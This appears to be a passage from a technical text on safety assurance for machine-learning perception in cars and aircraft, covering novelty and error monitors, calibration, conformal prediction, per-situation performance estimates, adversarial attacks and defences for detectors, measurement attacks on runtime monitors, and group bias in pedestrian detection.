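The weak point of a distance score is the features it uses. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that the score measures whether the features are unusual, not whether the picture comes from somewhere new. The detector has learned features that separate people from streets, and it may have none for a giant papier-mâché head. In that case, the picture's features resemble those of ordinary street furniture, so both the detector and the monitor miss the costume. The choice of model also matters. In the benchmarks of *CORE* (2026), the performance of feature-based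 scores varied more between two common types of neural network than that of any other family of methods.

A reconstruction score can measure unfamiliarity without using the detector's features. The developers train a second network to compress each training picture into a few numbers and rebuild it. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) describes using the error in the rebuilt picture as the score. A network trained only on dry and rainy streets will probably rebuild a snowy one badly, but a costumed figure 15 metres away covers few pixels and may add little to the total error. Dietterich says that deep learning has greatly improved anomaly detection in images, but that no method can guarantee to detect all novelty.

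### Calibrated confidence

The detector's own confidence is the easiest warning sign to obtain. To be useful, it has to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of detections with a confidence of 0.8 should be real people. Developers check this on held-out data. If only 60% of the detections scored 0.8 are real, they map that score to 0.6.

With a calibrated probability, they can derive the threshold from the cost of each kind of error. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, let the user set $\lambda$, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one missed object. If a detection is real with probability $p$, dropping it costs $\lambda p$ on average and keeping it costs $1-p$. The system should therefore keep it if

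$$\lambda p \ge 1-p \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p\ge\frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

If a missed pedestrian is as bad as 19 false alarms, the probability threshold for reacting is 0.05. Under this rule, a system would react, at least by slowing down, to a detection that is 95% likely to be nothing, which most systems would never show a driver. The preprint sets out the rule and a plan for evaluating it.

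Calibration holds for the kind of data the developers used to check it, so it does not fix the weakness Varshney sees in the reject option, which is that a model can be highly confident about an unfamiliar input. If the detector draws no box around a person, there is no confidence score to examine.

### Learning to predict misses

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) addresses those missing boxes by training an error monitor on examples of missed people. The monitor compares the detector's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model trained on unlabelled images. A network converts both sets of features into lists of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the lists. It is trained to make the angle small if the detector found everyone in the picture and large if it missed someone. Two unrelated lists of 64 numbers are almost always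 at a large angle to each other, so the monitor tends to raise an alarm when it receives nonsense.

Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of the photographs in which the detector had found everyone. The detector found 64.3% of the people in a standard set of photographs without a monitor, and 84.5% of the people in the photographs that the monitor accepted. Distance scores and similar methods barely raised the figure, leaving it around 65%, which fits the argument of Guérin and colleagues.

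The advantage shrank on unfamiliar kinds of image, with the threshold unchanged. In pictures with rain, snow or fog, the figure was 71.4%, against 68.3% for a nearest-neighbour distance. Across six kinds of unfamiliar image, including cartoons and sketches, it averaged 34.2%, against 32.8%. These figures support the abstract's claim of "large margins" over the older methods only on familiar photographs.

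### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. Suppose a model assigns one probability to "person" and another to "clear" for the lane ahead. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes the standard procedure, illustrated here with made-up numbers.

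1. The developers put aside $n=99$ labelled pictures that played no part in training. These are the calibration set.
2. They score each picture by how badly the model did, for example 1 minus the probability it gave to the true label.
3. They choose an acceptable error rate, $\alpha=0.1$, and compute $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil=90$.
4. The 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. Suppose it is 0.7.
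5. For a new picture, the set contains every label whose score would be at most 0.7, which means a probability of at least 0.3.

A picture with 0.95 for "person" gives a set with one label. A picture with 0.6 for "person" and 0.4 for "clear" gives a set with both, and the monitor can treat that as an alarm. If $C(X)$ is the set for a new picture $X$ with true label $Y$, the guarantee is

$$P\bigl(Y\in C(X)\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha$$

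The proof requires only that the new picture and the 99 calibration pictures are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls among the lowest 90 with a probability of at least 90%. This holds however bad the model is, but a bad model produces more sets with both labels.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all prediction sets, so those with one label may be right less often. A set with both labels is always right here, so all the errors fall on the other sets. If half of 1,000 sets contain both labels, the 100 permitted errors all fall on the remaining 500, and 20% of those are wrong. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. In an experiment on predicting vehicles' paths, *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally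 Robust Optimization* (2026) found that the ordinary method reached its target on average but missed a stricter one, which required at least 90% of calibration sets to reach the original target individually.

Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail on the road. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) note in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* that coverage can fail when the data distribution shifts. Weather is one cause, because a car that drives into fog records thousands of foggy images in a row.

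Taylor and colleagues measured the effect with a related method that limits the average share of objects missed. If $\hat R(\tau)$ is the share missed in $n$ calibration pictures at confidence threshold $\tau$, they choose the highest $\tau$ for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\tau)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

The second term acts as one extra picture in which the detector misses every object. The limit was set at 20% of objects missed. On photographs of traffic in bad weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog when a single threshold was used for all conditions. A separate threshold for each kind of weather kept the misses between 18.8% and 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per picture. On another dataset, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night with a threshold set on clear days. Separate thresholds reduced this to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false detections per picture,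 too many for a braking system to act on. The car would also have to detect the weather, and the estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not distinguish fog using the camera alone.

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tests whether calibrating for the worst case avoids that last problem. The guarantee then held in every test environment, but the prediction sets were much larger than necessary.

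### What alarms cost

Suppose the invented detector misses the pedestrian in 7% of pictures that contain one, and a monitor flags 80% of the misses and 5% of the correct outputs. Out of 1,000 such pictures:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian missed | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Pedestrian found | 46.5 | 883.5 | 930 |
| Total | 102.5 | 897.5 | 1,000 |

The monitor cuts silent misses from 7% to 1.4%. It also triggers the fallback in about 10% of cases, and about 45% of those are false alarms.

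Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues name these quantities in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022). The safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes (here 5.6% of cases), the residual hazard is what remains (1.4%), and the availability cost is the useful performance lost (4.65%). These percentages treat all errors as equally dangerous, but the full definitions weight each case by its consequences. The safety gain can be negative, since a needless alarm may itself cause harm. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes how researchers estimate consequences by running the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor.

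Improving the detector makes each alarm less likely to be correct. If the detector missed only 0.5% of pedestrians, with the same monitor, 93% of the alarms would be false. At 25 pictures a second, a 5% false alarm rate also means more than one false alarm a second. The car could wait for three alarms in five pictures, as the braking software does with detections. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce them to about one every three minutes, but they come in clusters, as missed detections do.

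Zimmermann and colleagues call the human side of this problem "alarm fatigue". A driver whose car slows down for no reason every few minutes will stop paying attention to the warnings or turn the function off. Engineers can raise the threshold to prevent that, but then the monitor misses more cases. The hazard analysis therefore has to specify the largest tolerable share of silent misses and the largest tolerable number of alarms per hour. If no threshold satisfies both limits, the monitor isn't good enough for the task. Engineers also have to choose the threshold using data that they don't use for the final test, and the resulting alarm rate holds only for similar data.

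### Three monitors on a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues tried all three kinds of monitor on a model that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The operational design domain was a cone of approach between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, within set angles, in clear daylight. Only 64% of the 12,212 training pictures in the public dataset were inside the cone, and the researchers removed the rest.

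The domain monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the cone. The novelty monitor measured each picture's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and edge content, and rejected the picture if any value was extreme compared with those of the training pictures. The error monitor checked the values in the model's last layer against boxes that the researchers had drawn around the values from correct detections, and rejected any detection that fell outside all the boxes.

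They tested the system on 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 other runways. A picture counted as an error if the model missed the runway, located it too inaccurately or reported a false one. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors let through | Correct outputs rejected | Wrong among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
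| Domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Novelty | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Error | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together catch about half the errors, and their separate gains nearly add up, which Dario and colleagues stress as evidence that the monitors complement each other. Gains from random rejection would nearly add up too. The last column shows that an output that has passed all three monitors is still wrong 17.7% of the time. The three reject 41% of all pictures and catch 9.7 points of the errors, while rejecting 41% at random would have caught 8.2. Only the error monitor clearly beats chance, catching almost twice as many errors as random rejection at the same rate. The domain monitor is meant to reject pictures from outside the cone even when the model handles them correctly, so some of its rejections of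 correct outputs are intended.

The novelty monitor did better in a second experiment, on pictures with added noise, blur, fog or brightness. Under the heaviest noise, the model was wrong on 81.6% of pictures. The novelty monitor rejected every picture, while the error monitor caught errors on only 4.7% of pictures, presumably because the noise also disturbed the values it relies on. In the heaviest fog, the model was still right on 71% of pictures. The novelty monitor let through errors on only 1.2% of pictures, but it also rejected nearly all the correct outputs. It missed most errors under moderate frosted blur, where the model was wrong on 38.6% of pictures and the monitor caught errors on 6%.

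This is good evidence that error monitors and novelty monitors fail in different conditions, so it makes sense to use both. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. The monitors were deliberately simple, and better ones may exist. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, break a landing model's internal values into 512 recurring patterns and check whether enough of those linked to the runway are present. Using 34 patterns, their monitor ranked a bad input above a good one 96% of the time, though on an artificial dataset. They call this "out-of-model-scope" detection, meaning that the model has not found what it needs in the picture, whereas Guérin and colleagues use the term to mean that the model's answer is wrong.

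### Estimating performance by situation

An alarm concerns a single image, but the manufacturer also needs to know how often the detector fails in use, and the car cannot count failures that it doesn't detect. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 papers, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note that the correct answers are often unavailable at run time, so teams monitor drift in the data as a proxy for performance. Like every novelty monitor, this can flag changes that cause no errors and miss errors that occur without drift. Dietterich suggests counting anomalies and near misses, which can reveal a new kind of failure before it hurts anyone. A car may have to infer some near misses, because if a pedestrian jumps clear and the car passes two metres away, its log shows a safe distance.

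Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, estimate performance directly from cases where someone has established the right answer. These can come from tests or from shadow mode, in which the model runs in a real vehicle without controlling anything. The method divides the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keeps a separate count for each. After $r$ successes and $s$ failures, the estimated success rate $E$ and the uncertainty $u$ are

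$$E=\frac{r+aW}{r+s+W},\qquad u=\frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

Here $a$ is the success rate assumed before any data arrive, and $W$ is the weight of that assumption. Herd and colleagues set $a$ to 0.5 and $W$ to 2, which is like starting with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. When the situation is uncertain, the car divides each observation among the possible situations according to their probabilities. If the probability of rain is 80%, a miss adds 0.8 to the failures in rain and 0.2 to those in dry weather.

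They applied the method to a detector trained on a large set of American driving images. They counted each person in the validation images as one trial.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

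The pooled success rate of 65% is badly wrong for fog at dawn, despite its apparent precision. Herd and colleagues treat the foggy result as too uncertain and suggest either more testing or restricting use. The case for restricting use first is strong. If the 22 foggy trials were independent, the success rate would lie roughly between 10% and 44%, well below the pooled rate. They may not be independent, since several people can appear in the same picture.

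The method depends on how well the list of situations is chosen. It assumes a constant failure rate within each situation, but Herd and colleagues note that misses may cluster around something the list leaves out, such as dark clothing at night. Adding clothing as another property multiplies the number of situations and leaves fewer observations in each. When Herd and colleagues wrongly assigned some clear-day results to fog, the estimate for fog rose visibly because there were so few real fog results to outweigh them. Old observations also keep their full weight, so results from when a camera was new would still count in its favour after it had deteriorated.

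## Adversarial inputs as a source of hazards

An adversarial input is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. Failure counts from rain or fog help a manufacturer predict later failures because the weather is not chosen to make a camera fail, whereas an attacker can choose the time, the place and what the camera sees. Fooling a model does not always endanger the system around it, and tests on whole cars have given very different results from tests on detectors alone.

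### Goal, knowledge and permitted change

Engineers use a threat model to describe what an attacker wants, knows and can change. In the case of the pedestrian brake, an attacker may try to hide a person from the detector (a hiding attack), which can cause a collision with a pedestrian. The attacker may instead try to make the detector report a person who isn't there (an appearing attack), which can make the car brake hard with a van behind it.

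A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate which changes to a picture would mislead the model most. A black-box attacker has no such access, but can prepare the change on a similar public model and hope that it misleads the target too. This transfer attack is the more realistic threat to cars, because manufacturers rarely publish their models.

The threat model also needs a limit on how much the attacker can change the image, since otherwise the attacker could replace it entirely. Colour values in a digital image usually run from 0 to 255. A common limit, written $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, lets the attacker change each value by at most 8, which people barely notice. An $\ell_2$ limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it allows a few larger changes or many tiny ones. A patch attack allows any change within a small area. Patches matter most for the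 brake because someone in the street can wear a printed shirt but cannot adjust individual values inside the car's camera.

Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* that engineering guidelines separate security hazards, such as adversarial inputs, from safety hazards due to natural disturbances. Mud on a camera lens may cover as many pixels as a sticker on a coat, but mud lands anywhere, while an attacker searches for the pixels that matter most to the model. A detector can therefore pass every test with mud and still fail with the sticker.

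Natural corruption and adversarial inputs need different tests. For natural corruption, engineers apply typical changes and measure the effect. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports such tests on the model alone, with the driving hardware in the loop, and with a vehicle on a public road. For adversarial inputs, testers have to search for the worst change within the limit.

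### Turning a threat into a requirement

The car industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, describes a threat analysis that resembles the hazard analysis for malfunctions. Analysts assess how feasible an attack is, rather than how often a situation arises, based on the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment the attack would take. The analysis for the invented car could run as follows.

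1. The analysts name what needs protection, here the detector's reports of people in the lane.
2. They describe the damage if those reports are wrong. The car does not brake and hits someone, which gets the highest severity.
3. They describe the threat, such as a printed pattern that stops the detector from reporting the person who wears it.
4. They trace what the attacker would have to do and rate its feasibility. Printing is cheap, but a pattern made for another model may not work on this one.
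5. They combine damage and feasibility into a risk, and decide whether to remove the function, reduce the risk or accept it.

If engineers decide to reduce the risk, they need a testable requirement. "The brake shall resist adversarial attacks" is too vague. A better version states that at 40 km/h the car shall stop short of a person in its lane who wears a printed pattern of up to 40 by 40 centimetres, in at least 95% of approaches for each pattern in the test set. The requirement must also specify how the test team makes the patterns, including how much computing time and what access to the model the team has. By the $3/n$ rule, 60 approaches without a collision are enough for one pattern.

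The words "for each pattern" are essential because an average can hide a pattern that always works. If nine patterns never work and the tenth always does, the average success rate is 10%, but an attacker who has tried them all will use the tenth.

Passing the test is evidence only about known attack methods. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, found that attackers can often generate adversarial inputs efficiently enough to have a computational advantage over defenders. The manufacturer therefore has to repeat the test when new methods appear, even if nothing in the car has changed.

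### Adversarial training

Developers can try to meet such a requirement by training the model on attacks. In ordinary training, they look for parameters $w$ that make the average loss small. In adversarial training, they look for parameters that make the average worst-case loss small:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\bigl(f_w(x+\delta),\,y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

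For a picture $x$ with the correct answer $y$, the inner part searches for the change $\delta$, within the limit $\varepsilon$, that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures. This has the same form as Varshney's safety reserve, with pixel changes in place of unknown future conditions.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The training program approximates the solution by taking perhaps ten small steps in the direction that raises the loss. Each step needs its own pass through the network, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation.

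Adversarial training provides no formal guarantee. It lowers the loss on the changes that the search found, and a better search may find others. It also leaves out changes that are larger than $\varepsilon$ or of another kind. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one adversarially trained network, tested on small photographs in 100 classes, kept an accuracy of 23.8% under attack at a limit of 8/255, but only 10.9% at 16/255 and 4.1% at 32/255. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests models against three measures of change instead of one to expose failures that a single measure misses. Even these tests do not cover a sticker, which may turn a black pixel white.

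### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing does come with a mathematical guarantee. Instead of classifying a picture once, the system makes many copies, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most frequent answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of the most frequent answer and $p_B$ an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for every change with an $\ell_2$ size below the certified radius

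$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The formula works because, when the noise is spread widely, a small shift of the picture can change the answer probabilities only by a limited amount.

For colour values scaled from 0 to 1, with $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is 0.32, since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)\approx-1.28$. No attack method, existing or future, can change the answer within that radius.

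The radius is small, however. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels contains 30,000 colour values. An attacker who spreads a change of 0.32 evenly over all of them can move each by about half a level on a scale of 0 to 255. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of 1.73, more than five times the radius, so the guarantee does not cover a printed shirt. Stronger noise enlarges the radius if the probabilities stay the same, but it tends to lower those probabilities by hiding detail the model needs.

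The guarantee doesn't make the answer right either. If the model classifies 90% of the noisy copies as "empty street", smoothing certifies that answer even if the street is not empty. The method also takes time, because the system can only estimate $p_A$ by sampling. If the model gives the same answer for all of 1,000 copies, then by the $3/n$ rule $p_A$ is above 0.997 with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.69. Sampling 1,000 copies of each picture at 25 pictures a second would take 25,000 runs of the network every second.

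### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report accuracy with and without an attack, but seldom what an ordinary model would have achieved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary models of the same or a related architecture. RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attack methods.

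| Test pictures | Permitted change per colour value | Mean accuracy without attack | Mean accuracy under attack | Mean loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

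The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the collection reached 93.6% accuracy without an attack and 75.3% under attack. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% without an attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a different model at the top of the same leaderboard, so the exact record is uncertain. The CIFAR-10 models date from 2018 to 2024, and newer ones may do better.

Bunzel reports larger losses, up to 29.5 points on CIFAR-100, when he compares robust models with the best ordinary model of any design. That figure combines the effects of robust training and a weaker architecture, so the last column is the fairer measure. About half the matches in that column use a related architecture rather than the same one. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points.

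For the invented brake, the loss would itself be a safety cost. Suppose adversarial training raises the failure rate in ordinary encounters from 0.5% to 1%, and lowers it from 100% to 25% in encounters with an attack. If $a$ is the share of encounters with an attack, the training prevents more failures than it causes only if

$$0.75\,a>0.005\,(1-a)\;\Longleftrightarrow\;a>0.66\%$$

That is about one encounter in 150, far more often than any carmaker would expect. The calculation relies on the disputed assumption that attacks occur at a stable frequency.

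### Stop signs in a simulated car

The danger an attack poses depends on how the rest of the car responds to the model's errors, so the model's accuracy under attack is not enough to measure it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured both accuracy and danger for attacks that hide stop signs from detectors. They tested five pairings of three published attack methods with four detectors. They printed the altered signs, filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and recorded how often the detector found the sign in each of nine distance bands.

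They then fed these rates into a driving simulator. The simulated car had software for tracking, planning and control, and approached the sign ten times at each of three speeds: 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h). It never ran a stop sign, even though the attacks hid the sign in 5% to 71% of frames, averaged over the distance bands, in tests of the detectors alone.

The 71% success rate overstates the attack's effect. The detector could not find even an unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away, and the average includes misses at those distances as successes. An unaltered sign scores 66% by the same calculation.

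Braking distance explains much of the rest. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop, so it had to detect the sign from at least that far away. Between 15 and 20 metres, one of the attacked detectors still found the sign in 90.4% of frames. The car's tracker links detections from frame to frame. With the settings of Baidu Apollo, a widely used driving system, it drops an object only after six frames in a row without a detection. At a miss rate of 9.6%, the probability of six misses in a row is below one in a million if the misses are independent.

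However, the simulator dropped detections at random within each distance band, whereas misses tend to cluster in neighbouring frames. It may therefore have underestimated how often the tracker loses the sign.

The protection also depended on the attacker knowing little about the car. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks for the distances that matter to braking, the car ran the stop sign in about 70% of runs on average. Braking strength mattered too. At 35 mph, a car braking at 6 m/s² needs about 20 metres to stop, and one of the original attacks never succeeded against it. At 3.4 m/s², the car needs 36 metres and has to recognise the sign while it still looks small. The same attack succeeded in 20% of those runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another.

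The results for pedestrians were worse from the start. The attacker here is a person wearing a printed shirt, and the ranges cover three detectors.

| Speed | Collisions with the original attack | Collisions with the redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 0% to 20% | 50% to 70% |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 10% to 100% | 80% to 100% |
| 35 mph (56 km/h) | 60% to 100% | 90% to 100% |

The study gives no collision rates for a person in an ordinary shirt, so weak detectors may have caused some of these collisions. The attackers had full access to the models, and the car had only a camera to find people. Wang and colleagues suggest checking the camera against lidar, which would make attacks harder but not impossible. They do not settle how much certified defences against patches would help a complete car.

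### Traffic signs and four commercial cars

The same five researchers and a sixth then tested commercially available cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the 2025 NDSS security symposium. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, but nobody had compared several makes. The new study used four car models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US. These cars show the driver the signs they recognise, so an attack succeeded if the correct sign did not appear on the display.

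The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they used transfer attacks. They prepared altered stop signs and 25 mph signs using three published methods and two public detectors. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign, method and detector, with three runs of each at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect and two worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers. Both successful combinations involved the stop sign and the same car, so the low average understates the risk for that car.

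Wang and colleagues offer a design feature as a possible explanation. In three of the four cars, the system stored a sign after seeing it for as little as one second. It kept the sign for at least 60 seconds after the researchers had covered it, and cleared it only when the car drove past the spot. A hiding attack therefore has to succeed at every moment when the system could store the sign, whereas an appearing attack has to succeed only once. If there are $m$ such moments and the attack succeeds in each with independent probability $x$, the success rates are

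$$P_{\text{hide}}=x^m,\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-(1-x)^m$$

With $x=0.5$ and $m=5$, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and appearing 97%. Applying this reasoning to white-box hiding attacks from earlier papers reduced their success rates from 57%, 87% and 48% to 7%, 45% and 5%. For one method that can do both, the resulting rates were 45% for hiding and 88% for appearing.

Memory thus reduces one hazard but increases another. If the hypothetical brake remembered every pedestrian it had detected, it would be harder to trick into missing a real one, but it would also brake longer for false detections. Engineers face the same trade-off when they let either of two sensors trigger the brakes.

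The memory's contribution in these four cars is uncertain. The attacks fooled only one car, which had the memory, and the only car without it resisted every attack. The results also fit the simpler explanation that patterns made for one model often fail on another. The tests also used few trials and low speeds. An attack that fails three times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. An approach from 50 metres takes 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than four at 30 mph. If the system needs one second to store a sign and the attack succeeds in each second with probability 0.9, the attack hides the sign in 10% of slow approaches but 66% of fast ones.

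The two studies agree that an attack's success against a detector poorly predicts its success against a car, and can either overstate or understate it. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the 2023 results and calls for tests on real hardware in which the car reacts to what it perceives. Such tests are most urgent for end-to-end driving systems, where one learned model handles most of the processing from camera input to steering. These systems may lack a separate tracker or planner to compensate for a brief error. According to *AD²* (2026), researchers have hardly studied how these systems behave under attack when each output affects the next input.

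### When the monitor's own measurements are false

The decision module in a Simplex architecture can switch to the verified controller in time only if it has the right measurements. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, works out when the module can still switch in time if an attacker falsifies some of them. His setting is a mobile phone network in which a learned controller balances load between cells, and some of the measurements come from handsets that an attacker may own.

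The main theorem concerns an attacker who controls up to $q$ measurement channels. It assumes that the measurements contain no noise, that the monitor intervenes only after the system has left a permitted region, and that the attacker can steer the system into states the monitor cannot detect. The monitor can then guarantee safety if and only if, after any $2q$ channels are removed, the rest still determine the system's state.

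The factor of two is easiest to see with sensors that all measure the distance to an obstacle. If a camera reports 30 metres and a radar reports 10, and one of them is false, there is no way to determine which from the readings alone. If a lidar also reports 10 metres, and still only one sensor is false, it must be the camera. Three sensors are enough to tolerate one false sensor, because removing any two leaves one that still measures the distance. Four are not enough to tolerate two, because the two false sensors can agree with each other and look as credible as the two true ones.

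Engineers can relax the condition in two ways. One is to have the monitor determine only the part of the state that matters for safety. The brake's monitor, for example, must establish whether anything stands within the stopping distance, but need not identify every object in the street. In a simulated network of six cells, this approach raised the number of tolerable false channels from one to two or three for some safety conditions and made no difference for others. The other way is to add measurements that the attacker cannot reach. With two trusted counters, the network tolerated one false channel. With three, the trusted counters alone determined the state, so all six handset channels could be false at once.

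If the condition does not hold, the monitor can still assume the worst state that fits its measurements. In one simulated attack, where the safe limit was 1, a monitor that used the false state presented by the attacker never intervened, and the system reached 52.9. With one that assumed the worst state, the system switched to the fallback in time and stayed at 0.58. But an attacker can then trigger the fallback at will, for example by making a car brake needlessly.

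Some attackers create hazards without falsifying any data. In a further simulation, attackers placed real extra load on the network. The monitor reacted correctly, but the fallback could handle two extra sessions per period and not five. Similarly, if a person steps out five metres in front of the hypothetical car, the car detects them but cannot stop in time.

Al-Eryani's paper is a single-author preprint whose experiments use small linear models, and its code is not yet public. The attack also requires accurate knowledge of the system. When the attacker's model was off by 1%, the false measurements became detectable in 92% of trials. These numbers do not apply to cars, because cameras and traffic are far from linear, but the argument about indistinguishable explanations still applies because it depends only on what the monitor can measure.

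### Rare attacks and deliberate attackers

Some engineers think adversarial inputs are a problem mainly in the laboratory, and they have a reasonable case. Most of the transfer attacks on commercial cars failed. Someone who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and also hides the sign from human drivers. Wang and colleagues did not count attempts on public roads in either of their studies. If attacks are as rare as these engineers believe, adversarial training could cause more deaths in ordinary traffic than it prevents.

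The opposing view is that frequency is the wrong measure. As Al-Eryani writes, "An adversary has no rate." If the brake fails on one natural picture in a million, an attacker who finds such a picture can show it to the car every time. Every car with the same software shares the weakness, so one published pattern could make an untried attack common within days, even after years of driving with no incident to warn of it.

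Both views are partly right, because they concern different probabilities. Testers can measure how likely an attempted attack is to succeed under a stated threat model, since that depends on the car, but they can't establish how likely someone is to attempt one, since that depends on people and can change overnight. A requirement should therefore limit the success rate of an attempt, while the feasibility rating determines how much effort to spend on the requirement.

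Calculations that combine sensors' miss rates also need to account for attacks. Suppose a car with a camera and radar is calculated to miss one person in 10,000. If an attacker blinds the camera, the car misses one person in 50, which is the miss rate of the radar alone. That is 200 times worse than calculated, but still much better than a car with only a camera would do under the same attack.

Spending on a defence is easier to justify if the defence also helps against ordinary failures. Radar, a tracker that bridges gaps in detection, and strong brakes protect a pedestrian in a dark coat as well as the target of an attack, and they don't reduce the detector's accuracy. Adversarial training can reduce accuracy, so it is easier to justify where an attack is feasible and the system has no other source of information, such as when only a camera can read a road sign.

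## Bias as a source of hazards

Bias means systematically worse errors or outcomes for one group of people than for another. A biased detector misses some people more often in everyday use, even when there is no attacker and nobody intends it. If few of the training pictures show children, for example, a car that relies on the detector may brake less reliably for children than for adults.

### When bias is a safety matter

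Bias in software becomes a safety matter when the errors that fall more on one group can cause harm. Much bias has nothing to do with safety. For example, a photo app that sorts pictures of one ethnic group badly is unfair to that group, but a misplaced picture injures nobody. A car that does not brake is a hazard to every pedestrian, but if the system is biased, this failure is more likely for some groups, so they face a higher risk.

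An average can hide this difference. Suppose the detector may miss a pedestrian in at most 7% of frames. It misses 90% of pedestrians 5% of the time, and the other 10%, say children and wheelchair users, 20% of the time. The average is

$$0.9\times0.05+0.1\times0.20=0.065$$

The pedestrian detector meets the limit with a miss rate of 6.5% per frame, but a group that makes up a tenth of pedestrians accounts for 31% of the misses. The detector therefore misses about 20% of this minority and 5% of the majority. The relative gap can be wider when the car has to stop, because the braking software needs three detections in five frames. If misses are independent from frame to frame, the car fails to brake for 5.8% of the minority and 0.1% of the majority.

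This detector would not meet the stricter requirement of success in 99.5% of encounters, because it fails in 0.7% of encounters overall. But a requirement on the overall rate gives less protection to rarer groups. If the smaller group made up 5% of pedestrians instead of 10%, the overall failure rate would be 0.4% and the detector would pass.

### Criteria for comparing groups

Engineers can write a worst-group requirement, which applies the limit to each group separately. If $m_g$ is the miss rate for group $g$, the requirement is

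$$\max_g\, m_g\le 0.07$$

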